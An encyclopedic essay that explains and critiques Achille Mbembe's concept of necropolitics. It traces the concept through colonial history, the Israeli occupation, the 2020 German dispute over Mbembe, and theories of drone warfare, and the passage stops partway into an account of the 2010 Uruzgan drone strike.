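# Achille Mbembe's "Necropolitics" and technologies of killing, surveillance and drones

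## What Mbembe means by necropolitics

Necropolitics is a term in political theory for ruling populations by subjecting life to the power of death. Rulers who govern this way kill some people and keep many others in conditions that constantly threaten their lives. The term comes from Achille Mbembe (born 1957), a Cameroonian historian and political theorist who is a research professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He won the 2024 Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for scholarship in the humanities, social sciences, law and theology.

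The idea first appeared in Mbembe's essay "Necropolitics" (2003), which Libby Meintjes translated for the journal *Public Culture* (volume 15, number 1, pages 11–40). Mbembe's French book *Politiques de l'inimitié* ("politics of enmity") followed in 2016. Duke University Press published Steven Corcoran's English translation of the book in 2019 under the essay's title, *Necropolitics*. Its third chapter (pages 66–92) is a new translation of the essay.

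### Sovereignty and the right to kill

Mbembe uses "sovereignty" to mean the power to decide "who is able to live and who must die" (p. 66 of the book), whereas most political scientists use it for the authority of states or of bodies that states set up. A planter, a trading company or a militia can hold sovereignty in Mbembe's sense, and so can a state.

Mbembe writes against a theory of democracy in which free and equal people reason together and make general rules for themselves. Henao Castro's *Necropolitics*, a 2023 entry in the online lexicon *Political Concepts*, connects that theory with the influence of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. Mbembe does not try to refute the theory, remarking that others have already criticized it. He is interested in forms of sovereignty whose central project is "the generalized instrumentalization of human existence" and the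 destruction of bodies (p. 68). Life and death seem to him a better starting point than reason because they are more tangible.

Mbembe takes the link between death and politics from two philosophers (pp. 68–70). For Hegel, a human being becomes a subject, something more than an animal, by knowingly risking death. Georges Bataille, the French theorist of excess and taboo, went further, defining the sovereign as the person who lives as if death set no limits and therefore has the strength to break the prohibition on killing. Mbembe offers no evidence for this philosophical premise, but the historical argument that follows can mostly stand without it.

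Mbembe's argument begins with biopower, Michel Foucault's term for power that manages the life of a population through means such as health, birth rates and records. Foucault argues that kings had a right to take life or let people live, and that from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries states took on a new task of making people live and otherwise letting them die. Killing then needs a special justification, because a state that guards its people's health has no obvious reason to kill some of them.

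Foucault found the justification in racism, which for him meant dividing a population along biological lines into those whose life the state fosters and those whom it may kill. Once people see the other group's existence as a mortal threat, eliminating that group seems to improve their own life and security (pp. 71–72). Racism is thus "the condition for the acceptability of putting to death" (p. 71). Foucault's fullest example was the Nazi state, which fostered the life of one population, exposed its own citizens to war and went on to the "final solution".

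Mbembe wants an older and wider history of modern terror than this. He mentions the guillotine, which extended to all citizens a form of execution once reserved for nobles and let the French state kill many enemies quickly (p. 73). He also cites the historian Enzo Traverso, who sees the gas chambers as the culmination of a long process of industrializing death, to which the factory, the bureaucracy, the prison and the army contributed (p. 72). But Mbembe says any such history has to address slavery, which he calls "one of the first instances of biopolitical experimentation" (p. 74).

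### The plantation and the colony

Mbembe treats both the plantation and the colony as places in a state of exception, where rulers suspend the ordinary protection of law in the name of emergency. The idea draws on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined sovereignty as the power to decide on the exception. Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher, added that the exception can become permanent in a particular place, as it did in the Nazi camps (p. 67). Teles (2025), in *Waste of Humanity and Sovereign Power*, examines what Agamben's concepts contributed to Mbembe's essay. Mbembe himself looks for the exception earlier than the camps and outside Europe.

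On the plantation, the enslaved person loses a home, rights over the body and political status (pp. 74–75). Slaves have a price and do work that the master needs, so he usually keeps them alive, "but in a state of injury" (p. 75), and whips or kills some on a whim to terrify the rest. Mbembe describes slave life as a form of death-in-life, but he insists that the domination was never total, since slaves could turn almost any object, gesture or piece of language into a performance of their own.

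Mbembe also describes the colony as a place where war had no rules. European jurists had based their law of war on two principles (pp. 76–77). The first was that all states were equal and each had the right to wage war and conclude peace. The second was that borders marked where each state's rule ended, and a larger line separated Europe from the parts of the globe open to seizure. A legitimate war was therefore one between "civilized" states. The conquerors did not recognize colonized peoples as states, so the law did not cover wars against them. Their fighters did not count as an army, so the conqueror drew no line between combatant and civilian, or between enemy and criminal, and had nobody to make peace with. In the colonies, Mbembe concludes, "the sovereign might kill at any time or in any manner" (p. 78).

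Race made this tolerable to the people who did it, because the conqueror denied any common bond with the native. Mbembe draws on Hannah Arendt, the political theorist of totalitarianism, who wrote that Europeans who massacred native people "somehow were not aware that they had committed murder" (p. 78). Arendt also held that the Second World War subjected "civilized" Europeans to methods once reserved for "savages". Mbembe reports this thesis but calls the question of where Nazi techniques came from "in the end, irrelevant" (p. 76). He needs only the narrower claim that sovereignty in the colony meant power outside the law.

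Even that is a very general claim about several centuries and many empires. Elsewhere in the book, Mbembe grants that historians have found much improvisation and weak institutions in colonial rule. He answers that this disorder made the violence worse (p. 26). He may well be right about the cases he has in mind, but he asserts it more than he shows it.

Mbembe bases his account of colonial space on Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and theorist of decolonization. Fanon described a colonial world divided into compartments, with barracks and police stations along the internal frontier and a crowded, hungry "native town" beyond it. Mbembe writes that sovereignty in such a place is the capacity to define who matters and who is "disposable" (pp. 79–80).

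### From biopower to death-worlds

Mbembe argues that necropolitics continues today. His main example is the Israeli occupation of the Palestinian territories. He also discusses the armed groups of late twentieth-century Africa (pp. 84–87). As states there lost the ability to raise revenue and control their territory, militias and rebel movements seized mineral deposits, taxed the people living nearby and traded through transnational networks. Mbembe calls these groups "war machines", a term he takes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. A war machine is part political organization and part trading company. It can split, merge with others or work for a state. It makes little effort to discipline a population, and instead confines people to camps, scatters them, mutilates them or massacres them.

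The essay's last case is the suicide bomber, who kills and dies in a single act. Here Mbembe returns to Bataille's sovereign, who is undeterred by death. He suggests that death may be the one thing a person under slavery or occupation still has power over (pp. 91–92), in which case resistance becomes hard to tell apart from self-destruction.

From these cases he concludes that biopower is "insufficient to account for contemporary forms of the subjugation of life" to death (p. 92). Necropolitics is his name for what the older term misses, and he uses "necropower" almost interchangeably with it. The same closing page defines death-worlds, "new and unique forms of social existence" in which the conditions of life give vast populations the status of "the living dead". (In the 2003 printing the definition is on page 40.)

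People in a death-world are biologically alive. Henao Castro describes it as a place where the lethal violence of war has become normal, many different agents can kill with impunity, and the public treats the loss of life as insignificant. People die there in two ways that reinforce each other. Some die by massacre, extrajudicial killing or enforced disappearance. Others die because somebody has left them with wrecked infrastructure, a poisoned environment or life-threatening austerity.

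### What the 2019 book adds

Most of the essay is about the colony, while the first two chapters of the book are about the democracies that owned colonies. Mbembe argues that democracy has always had a "nocturnal body" (p. 22), made up of the slave plantation, the penal colony and the empire. In his account, democracies kept the peace at home and sent their violence elsewhere. The United States was for a long time a "pro-slavery democracy", with a law of equality for fellow citizens and a law of inequality for slaves (p. 17). He puts the deaths in the wars of decolonization in Indochina, Algeria, Angola and Mozambique at 75,000 on the colonial side and 850,000 on the indigenous side (p. 24). He argues that this half-hidden violence is now becoming visible in the democracies themselves (pp. 6–7).

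Mbembe's explanation is partly psychological. He writes that contemporary societies desire an enemy (pp. 43, 48–49). Because this terrifying object "has never actually existed", people have to keep inventing it, and the Muslim, the migrant and the refugee have now replaced "Negro" and "Jew" in that role (p. 43). In his account, this desire leads to emergency powers and a security state that thrives on the insecurity it claims to cure (p. 54). It is hard to see how to test this explanation. Mbembe argues from Freud, Schmitt and Fanon, and although he grants that terrorism is real (p. 33), he gives no way to tell whether a society craves an enemy or actually has one.

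Mbembe links racism back to the essay when he writes, "To a large extent, racism is the driver of the necropolitical principle" (p. 38). Organized destruction requires people to place little value on certain lives and to get used to losing them, and racism leads them to do both. He later distinguishes "nanoracism", the jokes, slights and insinuations of daily life, from the "hydraulic" racism of state machinery, such as racial profiling, detention centers and deportation (pp. 57–59).

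### Objections

The sentence on page 38 makes it more pressing to ask whether necropolitics, if racism is its driver, is just a new word for the part of biopower that kills. Foucault had already explained how racism allows a state that fosters life to kill. Henao Castro notes that Foucault also acknowledged, in his lectures of 1975–76, that colonization produced the racial dividing line.

The best reply looks at who kills and for whose sake. In Foucault's account, the state kills on behalf of a population it protects. Henao Castro (2015), in *From the "Bio" to the "Necro"*, points out that a range of half-independent agencies held the right to kill in the colonies, and Mbembe's war machines often protect no population at all. Henao Castro traces necropolitics to a colonial principle of power, "make die let die", which drops the fostering of life from Foucault's formula. The cultural theorist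 Alexander Weheliye also complains that neither Foucault nor Agamben analyzed how colonization invented racial difference as a foundation of the modern West. These arguments make a good case that biopower is insufficient, though not mistaken, and that Foucault's account needed extending. Necropolitics still depends on that account, since Mbembe uses it to explain why killing becomes acceptable.

The concept's range is a more serious problem. Mbembe applies it, or the argument around it, to plantation slavery, apartheid townships, African militias, the bombing of Serbia in the Kosovo war and suicide attacks. *Achille Mbembe* (2020), Critical Legal Thinking's short introduction to the concept, adds the refugee "crisis", ecocide and impoverishment. The people responsible want different things. A planter needs living workers, a militia wants control of a mine, and an air force wants a government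 to give in. A term that covers them all cannot explain why any one of them kills, or why one ruler massacres people where another deports them. *The Pessimist's Optimist*, a London Review of Books essay on Mbembe, reports a related criticism of his writing in general, that it stays at a "frustrating level of abstraction".

A defender can say that necropolitics is a classification and that Mbembe never offers it as a causal law. He distinguishes the occupier, who divides territory and watches it, from the war machine, which loots. In both cases someone governs a population by exposing it to death, and this gives a rough test. A siege that leaves a town's survival at the besieger's discretion would pass, but two armies fighting on an empty plain would not. A short bombing campaign meant to force a surrender is much harder to classify, and Mbembe gives little guidance on such cases. This defense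 supports the concept as a description, but anyone who uses it still has to look elsewhere for the causes.

Critics have pressed Mbembe hardest on gender. Henao Castro writes that his focus on race "comes at the expense of Foucault's history of sexuality". Mbembe discusses sex mainly through Bataille's abstract pairing of eroticism and death. He briefly mentions forced sterilization and bans on mixed marriage as tools of racial selection (p. 76), though both are plainly about sex and reproduction. The political theorist Shatema Threadcraft objects that Mbembe gives too little attention to the state's part in nonlethal bodily harm and in "overkill", violence beyond what it takes to kill.

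Later writers have extended necropolitics to gender and sexuality. Melissa Wright used it to study the murders of women in Ciudad Juárez. Valencia, in *Necropolitics, Postmortem/Transmortem Politics, and Transfeminisms in the Sexual Economies of Death*, applies it to the killing of trans and cis women in Mexico, and to the alliances that trans communities there have built in response. Jasbir Puar has argued that the United States took some gay citizens into the protected population on condition that they side with its wars, while Muslim men's sexuality became a mark of the terrorist. In her account, sexuality helps draw the line that Foucault and Mbembe attribute to race. In his 2019 book, Mbembe discusses people who denounce the treatment of Muslim women in order to hide male domination at home (pp. 60–61), but he is concerned there with the racist uses of gender and says little about how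 killing differs by sex. The extensions suggest that the concept can accommodate what Mbembe's essay left out. But Threadcraft directs the same criticism at Wright, so adding women to the list of victims will not answer it. An adequate account would also have to explain why the violence takes the bodily forms it does.

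## How an occupation controls ground, infrastructure and air

Mbembe calls the Israeli occupation of the West Bank and Gaza the "most accomplished form of necropower" (p. 80). Israel captured both territories in the 1967 war. Under the Oslo Accords of the 1990s, a new Palestinian Authority took charge of some towns and cities, but Israel kept overall control and its settlements kept growing. A Palestinian uprising, the second intifada, began in 2000. In spring 2002, after a series of suicide bombings, the Israeli army reinvaded the West Bank's cities. Mbembe published his essay the next year, and his account of the occupation (pp. 25–31 of the 2003 printing, pp. 78–84 of the book) largely describes that period.

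Mbembe treats the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territory as the model of "late-modern colonial occupation", which differs from older kinds by combining disciplinary, biopolitical and necropolitical power. He never says which practices belong to which power, so the examples here are an interpretation. Discipline, in Foucault's sense, means watching and training individual bodies, and would include checkpoints, curfews and travel permits. Biopolitical power would include the Palestinian population register and identity cards. Israel controls both, as Mbembe points out in *The society of enmity* (2016), a chapter of his French book published in English by the journal *Radical Philosophy*. Necropolitical power would include shootings, air strikes and the destruction of a town's water supply. A single checkpoint can involve all three, since soldiers there make travelers wait in line, check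 their identity cards and may shoot them.

Most of the physical detail in Mbembe's account comes from two writers for the website openDemocracy. Eyal Weizman, an Israeli architect, published a series there called "The Politics of Verticality" in the spring of 2002. That August, Stephen Graham, a professor of urban technology at Newcastle University, published "Clean territory", on the destruction of Palestinian cities. Mbembe reuses passages from both, sometimes nearly word for word. Both men were severe critics of the occupation. Their facts aren't necessarily wrong, but Mbembe had little to check them against, since he cites no official Israeli documents or Palestinian residents in these pages.

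Mbembe says necropower in the occupied territories has "three major characteristics" but numbers only the first, the fragmentation of territory (p. 80). The 2019 translation doesn't number the others either. The second is most likely vertical sovereignty and the third infrastructural warfare together with siege, because he discusses them in that order. Another reader could treat vertical sovereignty as part of fragmentation and count siege separately, but the argument doesn't depend on the numbering.

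### Cells, roads and hilltops

Settlements and checkpoints cut the land into what Mbembe calls "isolated cells" (p. 81). Under the Oslo Accords, which drew some of the borders, the Palestinian Authority received separate territorial "islands", while Israel kept the airspace above them and the ground beneath, as Weizman explains in his *Introduction to The Politics of Verticality*. Mbembe says that people need formal permits to move between the cells (p. 83), which gives the occupier the power to decide who travels. Since a permit system presupposes that some people travel, his claim that one aim of fragmentation is "to render all movement impossible" (p. 80) can't be quite right.

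Vertical sovereignty, an idea Mbembe takes from Weizman, is the control of territory in layers. Two road networks can cover the same ground and stay separate if one passes over or under the other wherever they cross. In *Roads*, part of the openDemocracy series, Weizman describes a system of 29 highways, totaling 450 kilometers, that would connect the settlements to Israel and bypass Arab towns. By his count, 400,000 Jews living on land occupied in 1967 could move freely on these roads, while about three million Palestinians were shut into the enclaves. Where a Palestinian route has to cross a settlers' highway, it usually follows a small dirt road dug underneath.

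One example is the Tunnel Road, which runs south from Jerusalem to the Gush Etzion settlements. Weizman describes how it crosses a long bridge over a valley that Palestinians farm, then enters a tunnel under the Palestinian town of Beit Jala. Under the Oslo Accords, the valley and the town came under limited Palestinian rule while the road stayed under Israeli jurisdiction, so the border at Beit Jala is horizontal and lies somewhere between the town's foundations and the tunnel's roof. Prospect's *Road to nowhere* describes a checkpoint on the same road that looks at first like an Italian toll station but is staffed by soldiers. Northbound cars with Palestinian plates can't pass it, so Beit Jala residents can't drive them to Jerusalem on the road that runs beneath their town.

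Hilltop settlements add observation from above. In *Optical urbanism* Weizman calls them "urban optical devices for surveillance and the exercise of power", a phrase Mbembe quotes (p. 81). Weizman cites 1984 guidance from Israel's Ministry of Housing that advised builders to face living rooms toward the distant view and bedrooms toward the settlement's inner public spaces. People who build on hills usually want a view, so the floor plans prove little about military purpose. Better evidence comes from Justice Vitkon of Israel's High Court, who ruled in favor of the settlements' legality and argued that terrorists operate less easily where residents are likely to watch them and inform the authorities. Weizman agrees with Vitkon that the settlements aid surveillance, but not that this is justified.

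Settlers often came for other reasons. In *The paradox of double vision*, Weizman quotes a sales brochure for the settlement of Emanuel that praises the olive orchards in the landscape but leaves out the Arabs who tend them. The brochure mentions Arab towns only in its passage on roads, as places to bypass. Mbembe gives religious attachment a large role, tracing the violence to two incompatible sacred histories of the same land (p. 80).

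Mbembe is less reliable on airspace, which he says is divided by a boundary into lower and upper layers (p. 82). His source, Weizman's *Control in the air*, describes this division as a proposal from peace negotiations. A future Palestinian state would have had the air up to the height of buildings and low-flying helicopters, and Israel would have kept everything above. When Weizman wrote, Israel controlled all of the airspace, so Mbembe's mistake understates his case.

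### The security argument

Israeli governments defend closures, the barrier and air strikes as protection against attacks on their citizens, and such attacks did happen. Weizman reports that Palestinian militants identified the bypass roads as the settlers' weak point and attacked civilian cars and army patrols there. Israel began building its West Bank barrier in June 2002, amid the suicide bombings. Mbembe discusses the bombers later in the essay, but he never weighs the security argument against his own explanation.

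Mbembe would probably answer that security reasons fit his theory, because a state that kills in the name of its own population's survival, as Foucault described, would give them and might well believe them. That is a fair point, but a state that was simply defending itself would give the same reasons, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

It is better to judge each measure separately. Self-defense explains missiles fired at armed militants fairly well, but it explains the bypass roads less well, because they protect people the state helped to settle in occupied territory. The barrier is harder to judge. The Nation's *Vertical Disintegration* contrasts the hope that the barrier would become a border, and so end the settlement era, with Weizman's view that Prime Minister Ariel Sharon meant it as the last line of defense in a permanent system of control.

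Later events support Weizman's account. Jerusalem Story puts the settler population at more than 730,000 and shows Israeli crews clearing land for a new highway, Road 45, in February 2026. Israeli authorities say the growing population needs better roads. Palestinians get separate roads, which the authorities call "fabric of life" roads, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *In the West Bank, segregated roads displace Palestinians*. Cruciati reports in *In the West Bank, new roads for an old apartheid* that Palestinian traffic goes through a tunnel where the two networks have to meet.

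### Policing from the air

Mbembe writes that in the occupied territories "most of the policing is done from the air" (p. 82). He takes his list of equipment from Weizman: sensors on unmanned aircraft, reconnaissance jets, Hawkeye early-warning planes, assault helicopters, a satellite and "hologrammatization", which Mbembe doesn't explain. Weizman describes a two-lens camera that takes two pictures at once. An analyst views the prints through special glasses, sees the buildings and hills in three dimensions, and can pick out targets or judge the effect of an earlier raid.

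In Weizman's account, a targeted killing takes several aircraft. Planes and satellites gather images and radio signals, and an Apache helicopter receives live information about the suspect while on its way. The crew finds him, usually in a car, and fires a Hellfire missile. Sometimes a collaborator has already marked the car's roof with ultraviolet paint. By Weizman's figures, the Israeli air force flew 5,130 sorties over the two territories in 2001, and its helicopters fired 500 missiles. About a third of the missiles were fired in 45 targeted killings, or nearly four per killing.

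Mbembe calls such killing "precision-targeted" but also writes that "entire populations are the target of the sovereign" (both p. 82). These claims are compatible because the missile may be meant for one man, while the surveillance that finds him covers every house and telephone call, and everyone else has to live under it. The precision has limits too. Graham notes that strikes on alleged fighters also kill people nearby.

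Israel withdrew its settlers and troops from Gaza in 2005 but could still exercise control from above, particularly with drones. Global Challenges' *Aerial Occupation and Aerial Forensics in Gaza* adopts Weizman's later term for this, "airborne occupation". The case is good evidence for vertical sovereignty because Israel's control from the air continued after it had given up the settlements on the ground.

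### Bulldozers, siege and blockade

Infrastructural warfare is the systematic destruction of the water, power, roads, communications and institutions on which a population depends. Graham calls this "urbicide", the deliberate killing of a city. He reports that during the 2002 invasion, Israeli forces riddled water tanks with bullets, dug up roads, destroyed electricity transformers, smashed computers and looted medical equipment. Mbembe repeats the list almost item for item (p. 82). Donors estimated that the first major offensive did $361 million of damage to infrastructure.

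The most notorious case was the Jenin refugee camp in April 2002, where armored bulldozers flattened an area of 200 by 250 meters and left more than 4,000 people homeless. Graham reports that at least 52 Palestinians were killed, including at least 22 civilians. He also says that Israeli forces kept ambulances out of the war zones during the invasion, so some of the wounded slowly bled to death. Mbembe may mean such deaths when he writes that "invisible killing is added to outright executions" (p. 83), but he does not define the phrase.

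Sharon said the invasion was meant to destroy the "terrorist infrastructure" behind the suicide attacks. Graham believes its real purpose was to destroy the foundations of a Palestinian state, and quotes an Israeli minister's stated aim in 2001 to "convert the life of Palestinians into hell". The water tanks fit Graham's explanation better than Sharon's, though an army hunting for bombers would have wanted the hard disks that soldiers took from computers. Graham also gives a tactical reason for the bulldozing in Jenin. Thirteen Israeli soldiers had died there on April 9, and tanks couldn't otherwise reach the center of the camp.

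Mbembe leaves out the tactical reason for the demolition, which matters because an army can flatten a neighborhood to protect its soldiers without meaning to govern anyone. The deaths of those soldiers also count against his claim that the occupier has "absolute domination" over the inhabitants (p. 82). He was more careful about the plantation, where he insisted that domination was never total. The aftermath in Jenin supports him better. According to Graham, the army blocked all attempts to rebuild, which kept the residents homeless and the camp open to tanks.

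A policy can respond to a real security problem and still be necropolitical. Palestinians had been shooting from the area of Beit Jala, the town above the Tunnel Road, into Gilo, a Jewish settlement on the edge of Jerusalem. Graham quotes a January 2001 interview in which Sharon, soon to become prime minister, said he "would eliminate the first row of houses in Beit Jela", and then the second row if the shooting went on. This would have punished every household in the front row, whoever had fired.

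Siege makes such measures routine. Troops seal off a town, destroy its civil institutions and deprive its people of income, and a local commander is free to decide "whom to shoot and when" (p. 83). In the 2019 book Mbembe describes a later form of siege in Gaza, the "modulated blockade" (p. 97). It limits who and what can enter or leave without necessarily cutting off supplies completely. Periodic military escalations and assassinations interrupt the closure. Mbembe concludes that Gaza's rulers govern through "abdication of any responsibility" for the lives of the people inside.

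The word "modulated" suggests otherwise, since a power that adjusts how much food and fuel comes in has taken charge of those lives to a considerable degree. Mbembe's only source for the passage is a 2016 article by the political theorist Yves Winter. Mbembe doesn't mention the armed Islamist movement Hamas, or Egypt, which controlled the Strip's southern border when he wrote. Israel says it imposed the blockade because Hamas took over Gaza in 2007.

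### The Gulf War and Kosovo

Mbembe finds similar destruction in two wars without an occupation, the American-led Gulf War of 1991 and NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 (pp. 83–84). He follows the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argues that wars of the globalization era don't aim to take territory and are ideally hit-and-run affairs. In the Gulf, smart bombs, laser-guided missiles and unmanned aircraft quickly crippled the enemy. In Serbia, NATO destroyed bridges, railroads, oil depots, heating plants, power stations and water treatment facilities. Mbembe writes that such a strategy, especially when combined with sanctions, results in "shutting down the enemy's life-support system" (p. 83).

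Mbembe's most striking example is the Pancevo petrochemical complex on the outskirts of Belgrade. Its destruction left vinyl chloride, ammonia, mercury and dioxin in the area. He quotes the political scientist Thomas W. Smith, who reported that pregnant women there were told to seek abortions and that all local women were advised to avoid pregnancy for two years. Pancevo best supports treating bombing and occupation together, because the harm outlasted the war and affected whether children would be born.

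But NATO wanted Serbian forces out of Kosovo, and the 1991 coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait. Mbembe mentions neither aim. If an air force can destroy a country's water and power supplies without wanting to rule it, then infrastructural warfare isn't unique to colonial occupation, and a ruined power station isn't enough evidence to tell whether the attack was necropolitical.

### Apartheid and the "laboratory"

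In *The society of enmity*, Mbembe writes that the occupation's checkpoints, closures and demolitions "recall the reviled model of apartheid", but that the comparison doesn't fully capture them. South Africa's white minority needed black labor and couldn't separate from it completely without ruining itself. Israel's system can go further, toward abandonment or "strangulation". He adds that its "hi-tech" character makes its effects on the Palestinian body "much more formidable" than those of apartheid's "relatively primitive" operations.

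The argument from labor is stronger than the argument from technology because it gives a reason for the Israeli occupation and apartheid to differ. It also implies that closures should tighten as Israel relies less on Palestinian workers, which can be tested. Mbembe supports the argument from technology largely with demolitions, saying that the ruins in South Africa never reached such a scale. But bulldozers are old machines, and apartheid governments forcibly moved millions of black South Africans without drones or satellites. Mbembe also doesn't offer the measure of harm he would need to rank the two systems.

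*The society of enmity* also claims that the occupation serves as a "laboratory" for techniques of control, surveillance and separation that are spreading elsewhere. In the 2019 book, Mbembe similarly writes that Gaza "might well prefigure what is yet to come" (p. 97). His examples in the earlier text are closures, curfews and limits on entry, but he names no government that learned any of them from Israel, and states have long used curfews and walls. The claim is more plausible for surveillance equipment, which a company can test in one place and sell in another, but it would take sales records or training agreements to show this.

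### The German dispute of 2020

These comparisons caused a public row in Germany. The Ruhrtriennale, a publicly funded arts festival, had invited Mbembe to give its opening speech in 2020. On March 25 Lorenz Deutsch, a regional politician of the Free Democratic Party, published an open letter criticizing the invitation. New Frame reports that Deutsch quoted *The society of enmity* to accuse Mbembe of comparing Israel with apartheid South Africa and of relativizing the Holocaust. Mbembe had also signed a petition from the movement to boycott Israel, according to *Why Achille Mbembe was accused of anti-Semitism* (Peschel, 2020).

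Felix Klein, the federal commissioner against antisemitism, then said that Mbembe had "questioned Israel's right to exist" and had compared apartheid to the Holocaust, a comparison Klein considered out of the question given Germany's historical responsibility. The Algemeiner reported his remarks in *German Jewish Group Slams Festival Invite to Prominent Academic Accused of Antisemitism*. The Jerusalem Post's *German Jewish head opposes BDS speaker, wants anti-Israel director fired* reported that Josef Schuster, head of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, said Mbembe's writings present Israel's treatment of the Palestinians as worse than the Holocaust. The pandemic led to the festival's cancellation, but the argument continued.

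The disputed sentence in *The society of enmity* describes apartheid and the destruction of Europe's Jews as "two emblematic manifestations" of a fantasy of separation, the second taking place "in an extreme fashion and within a quite different setting". In the Goethe-Institut's *The Specters of Comparison*, the memory scholar Michael Rothberg argues that the sentence neither equates the two nor relativizes the Holocaust, and reads it as speculation about what makes racist systems possible. Aleida Assmann, who has written widely on German memory, pointed out that historians have to compare and that comparing is not equating. The text supports them. Klein was right that Mbembe makes a comparison, but Schuster's charge doesn't match the essay, which ranks Israel's methods above apartheid's but makes no such claim about the Holocaust.

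Mbembe replied in the newspaper *Die Zeit* that the allegations were unfounded and that antisemitism is "a terrible crime". The Jewish Press (2020) reported, with some scorn, that a group of Jewish scholars and artists from Israel and elsewhere had asked the interior minister to replace Klein. The BESA Center's *Whitewashing Achille Mbembe's Antisemitism* called the defense of Mbembe one of the most aggressive campaigns to whitewash antisemitism in recent years.

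The critics had stronger evidence in a foreword that Mbembe wrote for the book *Apartheid Israel*. Peschel quotes it as calling the occupation "the greatest moral scandal of our times" and saying that those responsible are willing to go as far as "carnage, destruction, incremental extermination". These are grave accusations for a two-page foreword. Even *Wie Achille Mbembe des Antisemitismus bezichtigt wurde*, a sympathetic German journal article, admits that he sometimes makes rhetorically dramatic statements. In *On the Mbembe Anti-Semitism Debate in Germany*, Michaels complains that the debate at first focused on the same few passages, with almost no criticism of the arguments in his works.

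## Killing from a distance and the study of drones

Toward the end of the 2003 essay, Mbembe describes two opposing ways of killing in Palestine (pp. 35–37 of the 2003 printing). He takes the first, the "logic of survival", from Elias Canetti's *Crowds and Power*. Canetti's survivor has faced death, killed his attackers and is alive among the bodies. His horror at the sight of death turns into satisfaction that somebody else has died, and each enemy he kills makes him feel safer. A killer who follows the second, the "logic of martyrdom", gives up that safety. The suicide bomber has to get close to the victims with a weapon hidden on the body, and can't kill them without dying too.

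Mbembe asks what intrinsic difference there is between killing with a helicopter's missiles and killing with one's own body. He also quotes Zygmunt Bauman on "pilots-turned-computer-operators", who are too far away and pass too quickly to see what they have done to people. In the 2019 book, Mbembe also asks whether killing innocent civilians with a drone is "blinder, more moral, or more clinical" than slitting a throat (p. 31). Just before this, he describes special operations in which soldiers kill supposed enemies at point-blank range, without warning or any risk that the enemy will hit back. Distance seems to matter less to him here than the killer's safety.

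Mbembe doesn't answer his own question, and drones take up very little of either text. Apart from that one sentence, they appear mainly in lists of military equipment, such as his list for the air policing of the occupied territories, so later writers had to develop the theory of drones themselves.

Mbembe is right if his point is that the choice of weapon makes no moral difference to a dead civilian. But comparing beheadings with drone strikes leaves out what the killer believes. Someone who beheads a captive usually knows who the captive is, while a drone crew that kills civilians may have mistaken them for fighters. How far the mistake excuses the crew depends on how they came to make it.

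### Chamayou on killing without risk

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Mbembe thanks in the book's acknowledgments, made the contrast between the suicide attacker and the drone part of a full theory in *Théorie du drone* (2013), published in English as *A Theory of the Drone* (2015). In his account, suicide attackers turn their bodies into weapons, while drone operators remove theirs from the fight altogether. The comparison is older than armed drones. Gregory (2012), in *Moving targets and violent geographies*, points out that the critic Walter Benjamin was already contrasting remote-controlled aircraft with human sacrifice in 1936.

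Chamayou takes the logic of survival further than Mbembe did by applying it to drone crews in Nevada, who, unlike Canetti's survivor, have not been in danger. He argues that when one side is in no danger, war turns into hunting, in which that side searches and the other can only hide. He thinks soldiers may kill in war because their enemies may kill them too, so the permission loses its basis once one side runs no risk. He uses "necroethics" for the doctrine that drones are humane because they kill so precisely.

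The argument about permission is weaker than the description of the hunt. The law of war has never required attackers to expose themselves, and a gunner firing from many miles behind the front may be nearly as safe as a drone pilot. The description of the hunt fits the American killings in Pakistan's tribal areas, where there were few American troops to protect. It fits Afghanistan less well, because drone crews there often supported soldiers on the ground whom they knew to be in real danger.

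### Arkin, Sharkey and Allinson

Jamie Allinson's "The Necropolitics of Drones" (*International Political Sociology*, 2015) is about how people choose the victims of drone strikes. Allinson joins a debate over what would happen if weapons were autonomous, meaning that they selected and attacked targets without a further human decision. Allinson's main example, the American Predator drone, is not autonomous, since people fly it and decide when it fires.

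Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that robots could eventually kill more lawfully than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010), Arkin added that a robot could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He gave the example of the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

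Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, replied that robots could not tell civilians from fighters. A sensor can detect a person, but the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. People make the distinction by understanding what others are doing and why.

Allinson's objection applies both to Arkin, who wants to improve on human judgment, and to Sharkey, who wants to keep it. Allinson argues that the human operator already follows a rule that puts certain people in a category of threat before anyone knows what they are doing. A machine that replaced the operator would apply the same rule. Allinson calls this rule necropolitical, because everyone in the category is taken to "pose a lethal threat to be met with equally lethal violence" (p. 123). It is also racist in Foucault's sense, even if the crew applying it hates nobody, since it divides people into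 those whose lives the military protects and those it may kill.

Sharkey and Arkin can both answer this argument. Sharkey can accept that people sort badly and still expect machines to do worse. Arkin can say that a rule in software is easier to inspect and rewrite than a habit of mind, an argument that matters more now that programs such as Israel's Lavender do some of the sorting. Most of the evidence for Allinson's claim about the human operator comes from one night in Afghanistan.

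### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, when three vehicles came down the mountain roads to the north. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed what followed from the army's investigation file, in an essay that begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on Geographical Imaginations. The passengers included men going to look for work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, and families on their way to doctors or relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were traveling together for safety.

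A crew at Creech Air Force Base, outside Las Vegas, flew the Predator that followed the convoy, controlling it by satellite. At Hurlburt Field in Florida, analysts known as screeners watched the same video. Andrew Cockburn writes in HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an excerpt from his book, that one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions and sent them to Nevada through a chat program. The pilot then radioed a controller at Khod, who was with the troops and advised the ground force commander. The screeners couldn't speak to the controller, so he heard only the conclusions that the pilot passed on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), the military tracked the convoy for more than four hours, and the Predator was there for more than three of them.

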